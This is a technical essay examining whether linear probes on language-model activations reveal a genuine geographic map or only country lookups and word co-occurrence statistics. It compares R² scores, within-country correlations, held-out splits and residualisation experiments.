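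This comparison is a much weaker test than the one for months. Karkada and colleagues chose the numbers 10 and 20 by eye, though they report that the maps are not sensitive to the choice. The 10 can't have been fitted to the data, because entries of $M^\star$ never exceed 2, but it affects only the sizes of the components, not their shapes. They don't plot measured association against distance for the states or give a numerical score for the match. For both Gemma models the prompt was "The location of the US state" followed by the name, which may bring out geography more than the name alone would. They also left out Gemma 2 2B's largest component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest. The similarities between the states' vectors also contain other signals, although the geographic pattern dominates.

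### Distance in news and on Wikipedia

Geographers have measured how often texts mention two cities together, which tests the assumption more directly. Hu, Ye and Shaw (2017), in *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles*, studied the 100 largest cities of the contiguous United States in more than 500,000 articles from *The Guardian*, published between 2006 and 2015. They fitted a gravity model,

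$$c_{ij} \propto \frac{c_i c_j}{d_{ij}^{\beta}}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of articles that mention both cities, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the numbers that mention each one, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. This has the same form as Karkada and colleagues' assumption, with a power of distance in place of an exponential.

The model fit best with β = 0.23 and explained 65 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the counts. Part of that comes from how often each city is mentioned, so the figure overstates the role of distance. At this value of β, doubling the distance lowers joint mentions by 15 per cent, and cities 4,000 kilometres apart appear together about a third as often as equally famous cities 40 kilometres apart. Hu and colleagues excluded pairs that never appeared together, which may make the decline look weaker than it is. They also counted mentions anywhere in the same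 article, and counts within 16 words might decline more steeply with geographic distance.

A weak decline doesn't prevent the components from forming a map. If every association between the five towns were a tenth as strong, the components would have the same shapes and eigenvalues a tenth as large. But other signals could then have larger eigenvalues and fill the available dimensions first.

The strength of the effect also depends on the topic. Hu and colleagues obtained a β of 0.37 for crime and 0.32 for politics, but 0.08 for sport and 0.03 for human-interest stories. Sports news connects cities almost regardless of distance. The highest value was 0.61, for disasters and accidents, though the model fitted that topic less well.

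*Onomastics 2.0* (2013) found an even larger difference between types of text. It built one network from the English Wikipedia and one from Twitter, linking city names that occurred together. In the Wikipedia network, cities with similar sets of neighbours tended to be geographically close. In the Twitter network, this relationship was significant only for a narrow range of very similar pairs, and directly linked cities tended to be further apart than cities connected only through others. The paper does not explain the reversal. Wikipedia therefore seems to suit the distance assumption unusually well, and Karkada and colleagues used its text for all their word embeddings.

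### When the direct links are removed

The map may not depend on texts that mention two places together. Karkada and colleagues tested the equivalent idea with the months of the year. They set the association between every pair of months to zero and recomputed the word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the erased associations.

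*Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* and its conference abstract both describe this as removing all sentences in which two months appear together. According to the paper's appendix, Karkada and colleagues changed the entries in the matrix and left the text alone. Deleting a sentence such as "the ski season runs from December to March" would also have removed evidence linking "ski" to both months. The published experiment keeps that evidence, so it is a milder test than the abstract suggests. Karkada and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which analogies like king − queen + woman = man survived the deletion of every sentence that paired the words involved.

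The circle survives because of seasonal words such as "ski". In a second test, Karkada and colleagues used only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again with the links between months set to zero, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

Their explanation is a latent variable, a quantity that the text never has to state but that influences which words appear. For months it is the time of year. Each word *i* has a season $t_i$ when it is most common, and its probability in text about season *t* is

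$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

where *g* is largest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,[1 + \tilde{K}(t_i - t_j)]$$

so the association between two words depends only on how far apart their seasons are. The distance assumption is now a result of the model.

Suppose there are only two regions, with half of all text about the north and half about the south. "Oslo" and "fjord" each occur at 1.8 times their average rate in northern text and 0.2 times in southern text, and "savanna" has the reverse rates. "Oslo" and "fjord" then occur together at ½(1.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 1.64 times the chance rate, while "Oslo" and "savanna" occur together at 0.36 times. If "Bergen" has the same rates as "Oslo", it also has the same associations with "fjord" and "savanna", so the two cities get similar vectors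 even if someone deletes their association with each other.

The theory also explains why erasing such a small block has little effect. The eigenvalues of the slow waves grow with the number of words that the latent variable affects, but the erased block has only 12 × 12 entries, so with enough seasonal words and a fixed number of dimensions, the leading components hardly change. Vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole matrix would also reproduce the zeros in the erased block. This may be why Karkada and colleagues found that low-dimensional word embeddings reflected the geography of the states more faithfully than high-dimensional ones.

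They suggest that the same argument applies to geography but did not run the experiment on places. The nearest evidence is Barenholtz's finding that GloVe vectors keep most of their accuracy after the directions of country names are removed, which also suggests that many words carry the information. A closer test would set the associations between all place names to zero, recompute the vectors and refit the coordinate probe.

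### Borders, languages, empires and famous cities

Borders break the assumption most obviously, because two towns in the same country usually have more to do with each other than two towns the same distance apart on opposite sides of a border. Hu and colleagues cite a study of news articles in which places were more likely to appear together if they belonged to the same administrative level or if one contained the other, as California contains Los Angeles.

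In an extreme case, the first two of the five towns are in one country and the other three in another, and the association between towns is 1 within a country and 0 across the border. After centring, the only component left is (3, 3, −2, −2, −2). A probe can use it to predict each country's average position, 1.5 or −1, which gives an R² of 0.75. These associations don't depend on distance, so a good probe score doesn't confirm the distance assumption.

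*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* develops a theory for cases in which the association between two words depends on the number of steps between them on a tree. For places, the tree would divide the world into continents, countries and regions. Real associations between place names probably reflect both the tree and geographic distance.

Shared languages and former empires connect places that are far apart. Lisbon and Brasília share a language and much history, but they are more than 50 degrees of latitude apart. Karkada and colleagues show that a yes-or-no attribute unrelated to location leaves the waves intact because it gets its own components. Language, however, is strongly related to location, so its components will partly overlap with the map. A probe that uses Portuguese vocabulary to locate places will tend to predict latitudes for Lisbon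 and Brasília that are too close together.

Colonial history can also help a probe predict longitude. Barenholtz looked for words whose GloVe vectors are closer to the names of places further east or west. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", and western places to words connected with American universities, such as "purdue" and "baylor". British spellings are a useful guide to longitude because the empire spread them to places such as India and Australia, which, like Britain, lie east of the Americas. The correlations with individual words reached 0.45. Barenholtz picked out the most extreme of 15,923 words, so the list illustrates information a probe could use but doesn't show that a probe uses it.

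Fame alone does not make a city harder to locate. If New York became ten times as common in every kind of text, $P_{ij}$ and $P_iP_j$ would both rise tenfold and $M^\star$ would stay the same. A city is harder to locate when it appears alongside all other places equally, near or far. Its associations with them are then all close to zero, and a probe relying on them would place it near the average location. New York was the dominant city in all four topic networks that Hu and colleagues drew, which they think may partly reflect the location of *The Guardian*'s main American office. New York's associations with local words such as "Manhattan" and "Hudson" should still indicate where it is.

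Karkada and colleagues treat geography as a flat region with edges, which creates a further difficulty when the coordinates cover the whole globe. Suva in Fiji and Apia in Samoa are less than 1,200 kilometres apart, but their longitudes are 178 and −172 degrees. The more similar their vectors are as a result of their association, the worse a linear probe will do on at least one of them. Probably too few places on Gurnee and Tegmark's list are near the 180-degree line for this to affect the overall score much.

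### Proof for word vectors, resemblance for language models

Karkada and colleagues prove that if associations depend only on distance, vectors built from the leading eigenvectors of $M^\star$ contain waves, and a linear probe can recover coordinates from these waves. The proofs cover regular grids and assume the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce $M^\star$. Whether real text meets the distance assumption has to be tested on data.

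They also computed their word embeddings from the eigenvectors, without running Word2Vec, so the agreement between theory and embeddings is evidence about Wikipedia's statistics. They rely on their earlier paper for the claim that training Word2Vec leads to the same vectors.

No comparable proof exists for large language models, whose activations depend on context. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which transformers learned the statistics of token pairs before more complex patterns, so pair statistics plausibly shape the activations. Their direct evidence on places is that the maps of the 48 states look similar in Gemma 2 2B.

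Two observations suggest that the theory leaves out a good deal. When Gemma receives only the name of a month, "May" is out of place on the circle in every layer. When the name follows the words "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer as the model uses context, which a static vector cannot reflect. On Gurnee and Tegmark's more varied list, the largest components of the Llama-2 activations grouped places by type, whereas the theory alone would predict broad geographic gradients.

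The resemblance between the maps could also have a cause other than co-occurrence. Slow waves appear in any set of vectors that are more similar for places closer together, whatever made them similar. A program that computed similarities from the true coordinates would produce the same components. We would expect to find these components in Gemma if co-occurrence shaped its activations, but finding them doesn't show that it did. Researchers could test this by training two small language models on texts that differ only in how often nearby places appear together, and comparing the coordinate probe's accuracy on each model.

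## Knowing the country and knowing the position within it

A probe can predict coordinates well even if the only location information in the activations is which country each place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this possibility. They expect Llama-2 to have an "almost orthogonal binary feature" for each country, meaning a direction in the activations that is present for places in that country and absent for all others. A probe could add up these directions, weighting each by its country's latitude or longitude, and would then put every place at the centre of its country. The probe would have learned where each country is from the coordinates in its training data, not from the model.

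### How a country lookup produces a map

Suppose the activation for a place in country *c* is a vector $v_c$ plus other information. If the country vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to everything else, the probe can use the weights

$$w = \sum_c \text{lat}_c\, v_c$$

where $\text{lat}_c$ is the mean latitude of country *c*. For a place in France, every term except the French one vanishes, and the prediction is the mean latitude of France. The model does not need to arrange the country vectors geographically. Randomly chosen perpendicular vectors would work just as well.

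The country-mean oracle shows how high such a lookup could score. For example, if one country has three towns at latitudes 40, 42 and 44 and another has three at 10, 12 and 14, the overall mean is 27, and the squared distances from it add up to 1,366. The oracle predicts 42 for the first three towns and 12 for the others, so its squared errors add up to 16. Its R² is 1 − 16/1,366, or about 0.99, although its predictions don't show which town in either country is furthest north.

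The within-country correlation measures how well predictions track a place's position within its country. It is the correlation, across all places, between the predictions and the true coordinates after subtracting each country's mean from both. The oracle predicts the same point for every place in a country, so the subtraction reduces all its predictions to zero, and its score is counted as 0. The same six towns show how far the two measures can differ.

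| Predicted latitudes | R² | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 42, 42, 42 and 12, 12, 12 (the oracle) | 0.99 | 0 |
| 44, 42, 40 and 14, 12, 10 (both countries upside down) | 0.95 | −1 |
| 30, 32, 34 and 20, 22, 24 (right order, countries too close together) | 0.56 | 1 |
| 40, 42, 12 and 10, 12, 14 (one town in the wrong country) | 0.25 | −0.50 |

### The scores on the world list

Barenholtz calculated both measures on the 6,690 held-out places that have a GloVe vector. He also calculated the equivalent correlation within continents.

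| Source (latitude / longitude) | R² | Within continents | Within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, name average | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, mean of token embeddings | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country-mean oracle | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0 |

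Differences between countries account for 96 per cent of the variance in latitude on this list and 97 per cent in longitude. The oracle therefore scores well above Llama-2-7B without any information about position inside a country. The oracle uses the true country, but its score shows that a good guess at the country is enough to reach an R² of 0.88, or even the 0.911 of the largest Llama-2 model.

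Llama-2-7B also orders places within continents much better than GloVe does. Barenholtz attributes most of this to knowing the country, since the oracle does even better. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's correlations of 0.35 and 0.23 are the highest of any source by a statistically reliable margin, but they are low. Entity vectors reach 0.25 and 0.11 on the places they cover, close to Pythia-2.8B's 0.21 and 0.13.

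Barenholtz also replaced each of the Llama-2-7B probe's predictions with the average prediction for all places in the same true country. This discards any ordering within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. For latitude, the unexplained share of the variance fell from 12 per cent to 7 per cent. About 4 of those 7 points come from the real spread of places within their countries, and the other 3 come from countries whose average prediction is off. Error within countries therefore made up about 9 of the original 12 points, more than twice the 4 that remain when every place in a country gets the same prediction. This means the probe scatters a country's places widely, and mostly not in the right directions.

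Some of the scatter probably comes from places that the probe puts in the wrong country. In the last row of the six-town table, five predictions are exact, but one town placed in the wrong country lowers the within-country correlation from 1 to −0.50. A correlation of 0.35 may therefore combine good ordering of most places with a few very large errors. Barenholtz doesn't report the correlation for only the places predicted to be in or near the right country, which would separate these errors from the ordering of the other places.

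The pooled correlation also depends mostly on large countries, because their towns can be much farther from the country's mean than towns in small countries. A town in Canada, for example, can be 40 degrees of longitude away. Position within countries accounts for only 3 or 4 per cent of the variance, so predicting it does little to improve the fit of a probe trained on the whole world. When Barenholtz removed country identity from the activations and fitted a new probe, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The low figures therefore partly reflect the world probe being fitted mainly to differences between countries.

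### Places whose country the model can name

One replication avoided wrong-country errors by removing the places most likely to cause them. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori (2024) used a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places. jacob_drori asked the model which country each place is in and removed the places it got wrong, about 7,000 of the 40,000. The probe then predicted a position in three dimensions instead of latitude and longitude, which avoids the jump in longitude at the 180-degree line. The average straight-line error on held-out places was 535 miles (about 860 kilometres).

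The globe looks accurate, but a country lookup would also do well, because the filter keeps only places whose country the model can identify. An error of 535 miles beats a lookup for many places in the United States, which are further than that from the country's centre, but not for any place in Belgium. The country-mean oracle's average error on the same 33,000 places would show whether 535 miles is better than a lookup overall, but jacob_drori doesn't give it.

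If a lookup knew the country only for the places that were not excluded, about 82 per cent, and predicted the world average for the rest, its R² would be roughly 0.82 × 0.96, or 0.79. Llama-2-7B scores 0.88. The comparison is rough because the two models differ and a probe may detect a country that the model fails to name. But it suggests that the activations often narrow a place down to a region, such as the Balkans or West Africa, even when the model gets the country wrong.

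### Probes trained inside one country

If the activations encoded only which country a place is in, a probe trained and tested on American places would have an R² of about zero. Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on 29,997 places in the 48 contiguous states, including cities, counties, postcode areas, colleges and natural features. The R² was 0.799 for Llama-2 7B, 0.825 for Llama-2 13B and 0.864 for Llama-2 70B. This is the best evidence that the activations encode more than the country.

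An R² of 0.799 implies a correlation of about 0.9 between predicted and true coordinates, far above the world probe's within-country correlations. Several differences could explain the gap. The American probe fits all its weights to one country, it cannot put a place on the wrong continent, and its dataset contains different places. Gurnee and Tegmark also removed most duplicate names of cities and counties, which makes the remaining names easier to locate.

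On the New York City list, the same three models scored only 0.219, 0.237 and 0.359. The list has 19,838 places, such as schools, churches, bridges and public housing, and many of them are obscure. Gurnee and Tegmark put all the buildings of a campus or an airport in the same part of the train-test split, so the probe could not learn where LaGuardia is from one terminal and apply it to another. They expected low scores here and point out that the largest model's relative lead is greatest on this list, which suggests that larger models might form detailed maps of individual cities.

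These results rule out a lookup by country alone, but not one that uses smaller units. Suppose each American state extends 3.5 degrees from north to south and its places are spread evenly. Latitude within a state then has a standard deviation of about 1 degree. If the standard deviation across the country is 5 degrees, predicting each state's mean gives an R² of 1 − 1/25, or 0.96. Large states such as Texas and California would lower this figure, but a state-mean oracle would very likely still score higher than all three Llama-2 models. In New York, R² is so low that imperfect knowledge of the five boroughs could explain it.

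Barenholtz did not run static vectors on either list, so his finding that language models gain least over word vectors within countries comes entirely from the world list. Nobody knows what GloVe or the entity vectors would score on American places. If entity vectors reached 0.8, the American result would add little to the case for an internal map, whereas a score of 0.3 would make it much harder to attribute the result to word associations. The lists are public, so the experiment would take little effort.

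Newer models' answers show the same decline in accuracy from coarse to fine locations. *GPSBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with coordinates, tested 14 models on matching coordinates to places. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, was right 96.5 per cent of the time for countries, 72.9 per cent for provinces and 23.0 per cent for cities. GPT-5.1 scored 81.1, 61.2 and 12.9 per cent. Some decline is inevitable because there are far more cities than countries. The province scores are more relevant here because getting a province right requires knowing roughly where in the country the coordinates are.

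### Features the size of states and regions

An ordinary coordinate probe can't distinguish a smooth map of the United States from a lookup with 48 entries, because latitude and longitude are the only targets it has. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced a method that leaves the target open. His Manifold Probe searches for whichever function of location is easiest to predict from the activations. For a place at location $z_i$ with activation $x_i$, it chooses a function *f* together with the probe's weights *w* and constant *b* to minimise

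$$\sum_i \bigl(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda_w \|w\|^2 + \lambda_f J(f)$$

The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. *f* must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which rules out the trivial solution where *f* is zero everywhere. The method then looks for the next most predictable function that is uncorrelated with those already found. It could find latitude, or a function that is high in Texas and low elsewhere.

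Modell applied this to 17,381 of Gurnee and Tegmark's American places, using half of them for testing. He made the main maps from layer 16 activations of Llama-2-7B. The best function he found was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and at every layer three functions were considerably more predictable than the rest. He then used Varimax rotation, a standard technique, to combine the first 32 functions into new ones that were each close to zero over most of the map. Many of the new functions were concentrated on single states.

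This gives some support to the idea that Llama-2-7B separates states, which a state-level lookup needs, but any 32 smooth patterns covering the country would tend to break up into roughly state-sized patches after such a rotation. Patches that follow state borders would be stronger evidence. Modell's functions were flexible enough to follow borders, with a grid spacing of about 0.6 degrees of latitude and 0.7 degrees of longitude, though the penalty on sharp bends tends to blur the edges. Comparing the patches with those from an artificial country with the same places but no states would show how much the borders matter.

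Separating states also doesn't rule out a map. The three most predictable functions vary over the whole country, and the model could represent both a place's state and its broader position. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which it represents a place as a combination of the nearest reference points at several levels of detail. If each place belonged to only one reference point per level, this would be a nested lookup. In a mesh, a town halfway between two reference points would be represented as about half of each, so the model could represent positions for which it has no category.

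Some regional features don't follow administrative borders. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, examined single neurons of Mistral-7B, another openly released model, on about 20,000 populated places in the United Kingdom, Italy and four American states. They used Moran's I to measure spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. Moran's I is near 1 when neighbours are very similar and near 0 when values are scattered at random. Of the 12,288 neurons they checked across three layers, 15 per cent had a statistically significant Moran's I of at least 0.3. One neuron's values increased steadily from the north of Italy to the south. They also broke the activations down into simpler components and found one that was high for all of southern Italy and low for the other places.

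However, every Italian prompt included the province as well as the place, and De Sabbata and colleagues averaged the activations over all the words in the prompt. Two villages in the same province therefore have similar activations partly because their prompts share a word. The gradient from north to south is more interesting, since no prompt mentioned northern or southern Italy. But the model could produce it by associating each province name with a region, and static vectors for the province names might well show it too. They did not test this.

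### Why random splits flatter every method

All the R² scores on places so far use random splits, so the held-out places come from the same areas as the training places. With four out of five places in the training set, a held-out railway station in Lyon has many training places around it, some with "Lyon" in their names. If a source gives nearby places similar vectors, for whatever reason, the probe can estimate the station's location by interpolating between those training places.

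Ecologists and geographers know this problem well. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites models of forest biomass in central Africa whose R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on how researchers split the data. For a global map of nematode worm abundance, R² was 0.46 with random splits and 0.19 when the test areas were separate from the training areas. Scores on *CityRep* (2026), a benchmark for numerical representations of urban areas, were also higher with random splits on most tasks, especially where the data points were densely packed.

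Those studies predict a property of a location, such as biomass, whereas a coordinate probe predicts the location itself. The probe can still interpolate from nearby training places in the same way, whether its inputs come from a language model or a baseline. Godey et al. and Barenholtz both kept Gurnee and Tegmark's splitting strategy, which makes their scores easier to compare with the original scores but gives them the same advantage. Subtracting a baseline's score doesn't necessarily remove that advantage, because the language model and the baseline may not gain equally from nearby training places.

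Separating the training and test areas can understate a model's accuracy. Linnenbrink and colleagues point out that it makes the test harder than the model's intended task if the model will predict for areas that the training data already covers. They recommend choosing test places whose distances from the training places match those in the intended use. For coordinate probes, a random split is therefore appropriate for measuring how well one can locate another place from the same list, but one has to withhold whole areas to learn how much of the geometry the probe supplied. One could do this gradually by removing all training places within 100 kilometres of each test place, then within 300 and 1,000, and comparing how quickly each source's accuracy declines.

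### Held-out countries

Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time from the probe's training data and tested the probe on that country. They did the same for American states and New York boroughs. The table gives the average proximity error, where lower is better and chance is 0.5.

| Units held out | Llama-2-7B, included in training | Llama-2-7B, held out | Llama-2-70B, included in training | Llama-2-70B, held out |
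|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| American states | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York boroughs | 0.331 | 0.473 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

When a country is held out of the training data, about one in six of the predictions for other places are closer to a place's true location than its own prediction is, compared with one in fourteen when the country is included. The error is much higher for a held-out country but still far better than chance. Holding out a state raises the error less. Holding out a New York borough raises it almost to chance level, so little of the accuracy within New York carries over to a borough left out of training.

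A strict country lookup should fail when a country is held out of the probe's training data. If the vector for Belgium is perpendicular to everything in that data, a ridge probe gives it no weight and predicts roughly the average location for every Belgian place. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probe usually puts a held-out country in the correct direction relative to other countries, but not in the correct absolute position. They take this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe has memorised how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees. They add that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that each apply across borders could also explain the result.

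A country lookup can also give partly correct predictions for held-out countries if the country vectors are not all perpendicular. Suppose the probe has learned that country A is 20 degrees north of the average training latitude and country B is 30 degrees north of it, and the two countries' vectors are perpendicular. A held-out country 25 degrees north of the average has a vector whose dot product is 0.3 with each of theirs and 0 with all the others. The probe places it 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 30, or 15, degrees north of the average. The prediction is in the right direction but too close to the average, much as Gurnee and Tegmark observed, even though the model in this example has only country features.

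There is good reason to expect such overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which words, from a list of 10,000, occur in passages of Wikipedia. When the networks had few dimensions, or when training penalised large weights, words that tend to occur together received similar vectors. They did not test countries, but if neighbouring countries often appear in the same texts, their vectors should overlap in the same way. The assumption that country features are almost perpendicular would then be wrong in the way that matters for this test.

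The held-out countries are therefore evidence against a model with an unordered list of countries, but they don't show whether the order comes from a map or from overlapping associations. The same test on static vectors could help, because their order can only come from word co-occurrence or, for entity vectors, from links. Neither paper ran this test. If the entity vectors also had a proximity error of about 0.16 on held-out countries, the test would give no reason to prefer the map explanation.

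### Held-out continents

Barenholtz did compare language models with static vectors on areas left out of the probe's training, but he withheld whole continents. He trained each probe on four continents, predicted the locations of places in the fifth, and calculated R² over the predictions for all five. The table also gives the scores for a random five-way split of the same places.

| Source (latitude / longitude) | Random split | Continents held out |
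|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | −0.52 / −0.89 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 / 0.60 | −0.40 / −0.94 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | −0.31 / −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | −0.22 / −0.64 |

The entity vectors scored −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. Every source did worse than predicting the mean of all the places. Barenholtz concludes that none of them generalises well.

Zero is too strict a standard for this test, however. A probe that knows nothing about the missing continent can at best predict the average of the other four, which is further from the missing continent than the average of all five. With five equally large continents and all the variance between them, such a probe would have an R² of

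$$1 - \frac{1}{(1 - 1/5)^2} = -0.56$$

This is only a guide, because the real continents differ in size and have some variance within them. By this standard, Llama-2-7B's longitude score is about what we would expect without any knowledge of the missing continent, and its latitude score is somewhat better.

The results for the Americas fit this reading. The median error in longitude was between 142 and 153 degrees for all four sources in the table, and Llama-2-7B's was the largest. If American places are typically near 90 degrees west and places on the other continents average about 55 degrees east, predicting that average every time would miss by 145 degrees. Some information did carry over for other continents. When Asia was missing, Llama-2-7B's median error in latitude was 6.5 degrees, compared with 12.0 for GloVe. When Africa was missing, its median error in longitude was 16.9 degrees,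 compared with 32.9 for GloVe.

Withholding a continent is much harder than withholding a country. A probe can interpolate Belgium's position from France, Germany and the Netherlands, which remain in the training data. With the Americas withheld, nearly all the training places lie further east, the exceptions being mainly Pacific islands such as Samoa, so the probe has almost no examples at American longitudes. The two tests also use different measures. Proximity error depends on which predictions are closest to the true location, so a country placed in the right direction but too near the average can still score fairly well, whereas R² penalises the full distance. The moderate results for countries and the failures for continents are therefore compatible, even though one paper presents its test as weak evidence of learned spatial features and the other as evidence of poor generalisation.

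A probe's failure on a held-out continent also doesn't show that the model lacks a map of the world. In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, a probe reconstructs longitude by adding up waves, and weights that produce a straight line across Europe, Africa and Asia need not continue that line across the Atlantic. The probe could therefore fail even if the model represents every continent accurately in this form. A fairer test would use a few known places on the held-out continent to shift, rotate and stretch the probe's predictions, then measure whether the remaining places are in the right positions relative to each other. Applying the same correction to predictions from entity vectors would show whether Llama-2's activations encode the continent's shape more accurately than those vectors do.

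## Removing the baseline from the activations

On the places that have an entity vector, Pythia-2.8B and the entity vectors both reach an R² of 0.79, but equal scores don't show that two sources carry the same information. Suppose latitude is the sum of two unrelated quantities with equal variance. If each source contains a different one of these quantities, each has an R² of 0.5, and a probe given both sources has an R² of 1. If both sources contain the same quantity, each still has an R² of 0.5, but a probe given both also has an R² of 0.5. Subtracting one source's R² from the other's gives zero in either case.

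Unequal scores don't settle the question either. Llama-2-7B scores 0.41 higher than GloVe for latitude, which could mean that its activations contain everything GloVe has and more, or that they contain different, better clues. We can test this by subtracting the part of the activations that the static vectors predict and probing the rest, or by giving a single probe both the activations and the static vectors. Barenholtz did both, and he also removed each place's country from the activations.

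### Subtracting what static vectors predict

Let *A* be the table of activations and *S* the table of static vectors, with one row per place in each. Barenholtz fitted a ridge regression that predicts the whole activation, rather than the coordinates, from the static vector. If *B* holds the fitted weights, the activations split into two parts:

$$A = SB + (A - SB)$$

*SB* is the part that the static vectors predict, and *A* − *SB* is the residual. He fitted *B* only on the training places, without using their coordinates, then trained a new coordinate probe on the residual. Neuroscientists also use this method, called residualisation, when they compare brain recordings with language models. According to *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023), Toneva and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022, removing the contribution of individual words to study the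 meaning of words in combination.

| R² (latitude / longitude) | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete activations | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Static part removed | 0.20 to 0.29 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

The ranges cover both coordinates and the different kinds of static vector. The part Barenholtz removed contains at most a third of the variance in the activations but accounts for more than half of the probe's score.

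Removing a third of the variance might lower a probe's scores regardless of what the removed part contained. To test this, Barenholtz removed random directions that together held the same share of the variance. A regression with 300 inputs might also remove useful information by chance, so he repeated the removal with static word vectors assigned to the wrong places. Both controls left the scores almost unchanged. The original drop in scores therefore depends on matching each place with its own static word vector.

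The drop in score after the subtraction doesn't show that Llama-2-7B's information about location consists of word associations. Suppose the activations contained the exact latitude of every place. GloVe predicts 47 per cent of the variance in latitude, so subtracting its contribution would lower the probe's score from 1 to 0.53. Much the same would happen if we subtracted the true latitude with enough random noise added to score 0.47, although that source contains no words. Barenholtz's controls can't detect this problem, because neither random directions nor mismatched word vectors single out location.

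### Removing the country

Static vectors and activations both carry information about the country, which could account for most of what they share. To test this, Barenholtz removed country identity from the activations. He represented each place's country as a list of zeros with a single 1, predicted the activation from this list by ridge regression, and subtracted the prediction. In effect, he subtracted each country's average activation from the activation of every place in that country. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations. A new probe on what remained had an R² of 0.01 or less for both coordinates in both models.

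The collapse follows from a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from neural networks. The theorem states that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average vector. Any linear function of the vectors then also has the same average in every class, so once France and Brazil have the same average activation, a linear probe must predict the same average latitude for both. The probe can explain only differences within countries, which make up 4 per cent of the variance in latitude on this list and 3 per cent in longitude. Even if it predicted those differences perfectly, its R² could not have stayed above about 0.04.

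However, the within-country correlation went up. The table shows this correlation for latitude and longitude, using probes fitted to the altered activations.

| Activations | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country removed | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country and static part removed | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.39 |
| Country and random directions removed | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.52 |

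The subtraction cannot have added this information, because it shifts a given linear probe's predictions for all French places by the same amount, which does not change the within-country correlation. With its old weights, the probe would still have correlations of 0.35 and 0.23. The whole increase comes from the new weights, so the complete activations already contained the better ordering and the world probe did not use it.

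Removing country means from the activations can raise a probe's within-country correlation because a probe minimises total squared error, and nearly all the variance lies between countries. Suppose the latitudes on a list have a variance of 100, of which 96 is between countries and 4 within them. Each activation has two entries. The first is the mean latitude of the place's country plus an unrelated error with a variance of 12. The second is the place's exact distance north or south of that mean. The best probe multiplies the first entry by 0.89 and the second by 1. Its R² is 0.89, about the same as Llama-2-7B's, but its within-country correlation is only 0.54 because the error in the first entry scatters places in the same country. That entry still gets a large weight because it provides nearly all of the probe's accuracy. Once the country means are removed, the first entry contains only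 error. A new probe gives it no weight, so the within-country correlation rises to 1 while R² falls to 0.04.

Places that the language model confuses with somewhere in another country are an extreme case of the same error. When a probe stops relying on the directions that separate countries, it no longer puts these places far from their true locations.

Barenholtz's conclusion that every source orders places poorly within countries is therefore too strong for the language models. That conclusion describes probes trained on the whole world. Correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 mean that Llama-2-7B's activations account for about 30 per cent of the variance in latitude within countries and 28 per cent in longitude, which is far from a precise map but not negligible. Separate features for states and provinces could still produce these correlations.

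The new figures aren't comparable with GloVe's within-country correlations of 0.06 and 0.05, which also come from a world probe and are probably too low for the same reason. Barenholtz reports the refitted correlation only for the two language models, but the third row of the table gives some evidence about static vectors. For that row, he removed country identity from the static vectors too, then subtracted from the country-free activations whatever the resulting vectors could predict. Llama-2-7B's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance left them at 0.54 and 0.52. The 95 per cent intervals for the difference, from resampling countries, run from −0.13 to −0.03 for latitude and from −0.17 to −0.04 for longitude.

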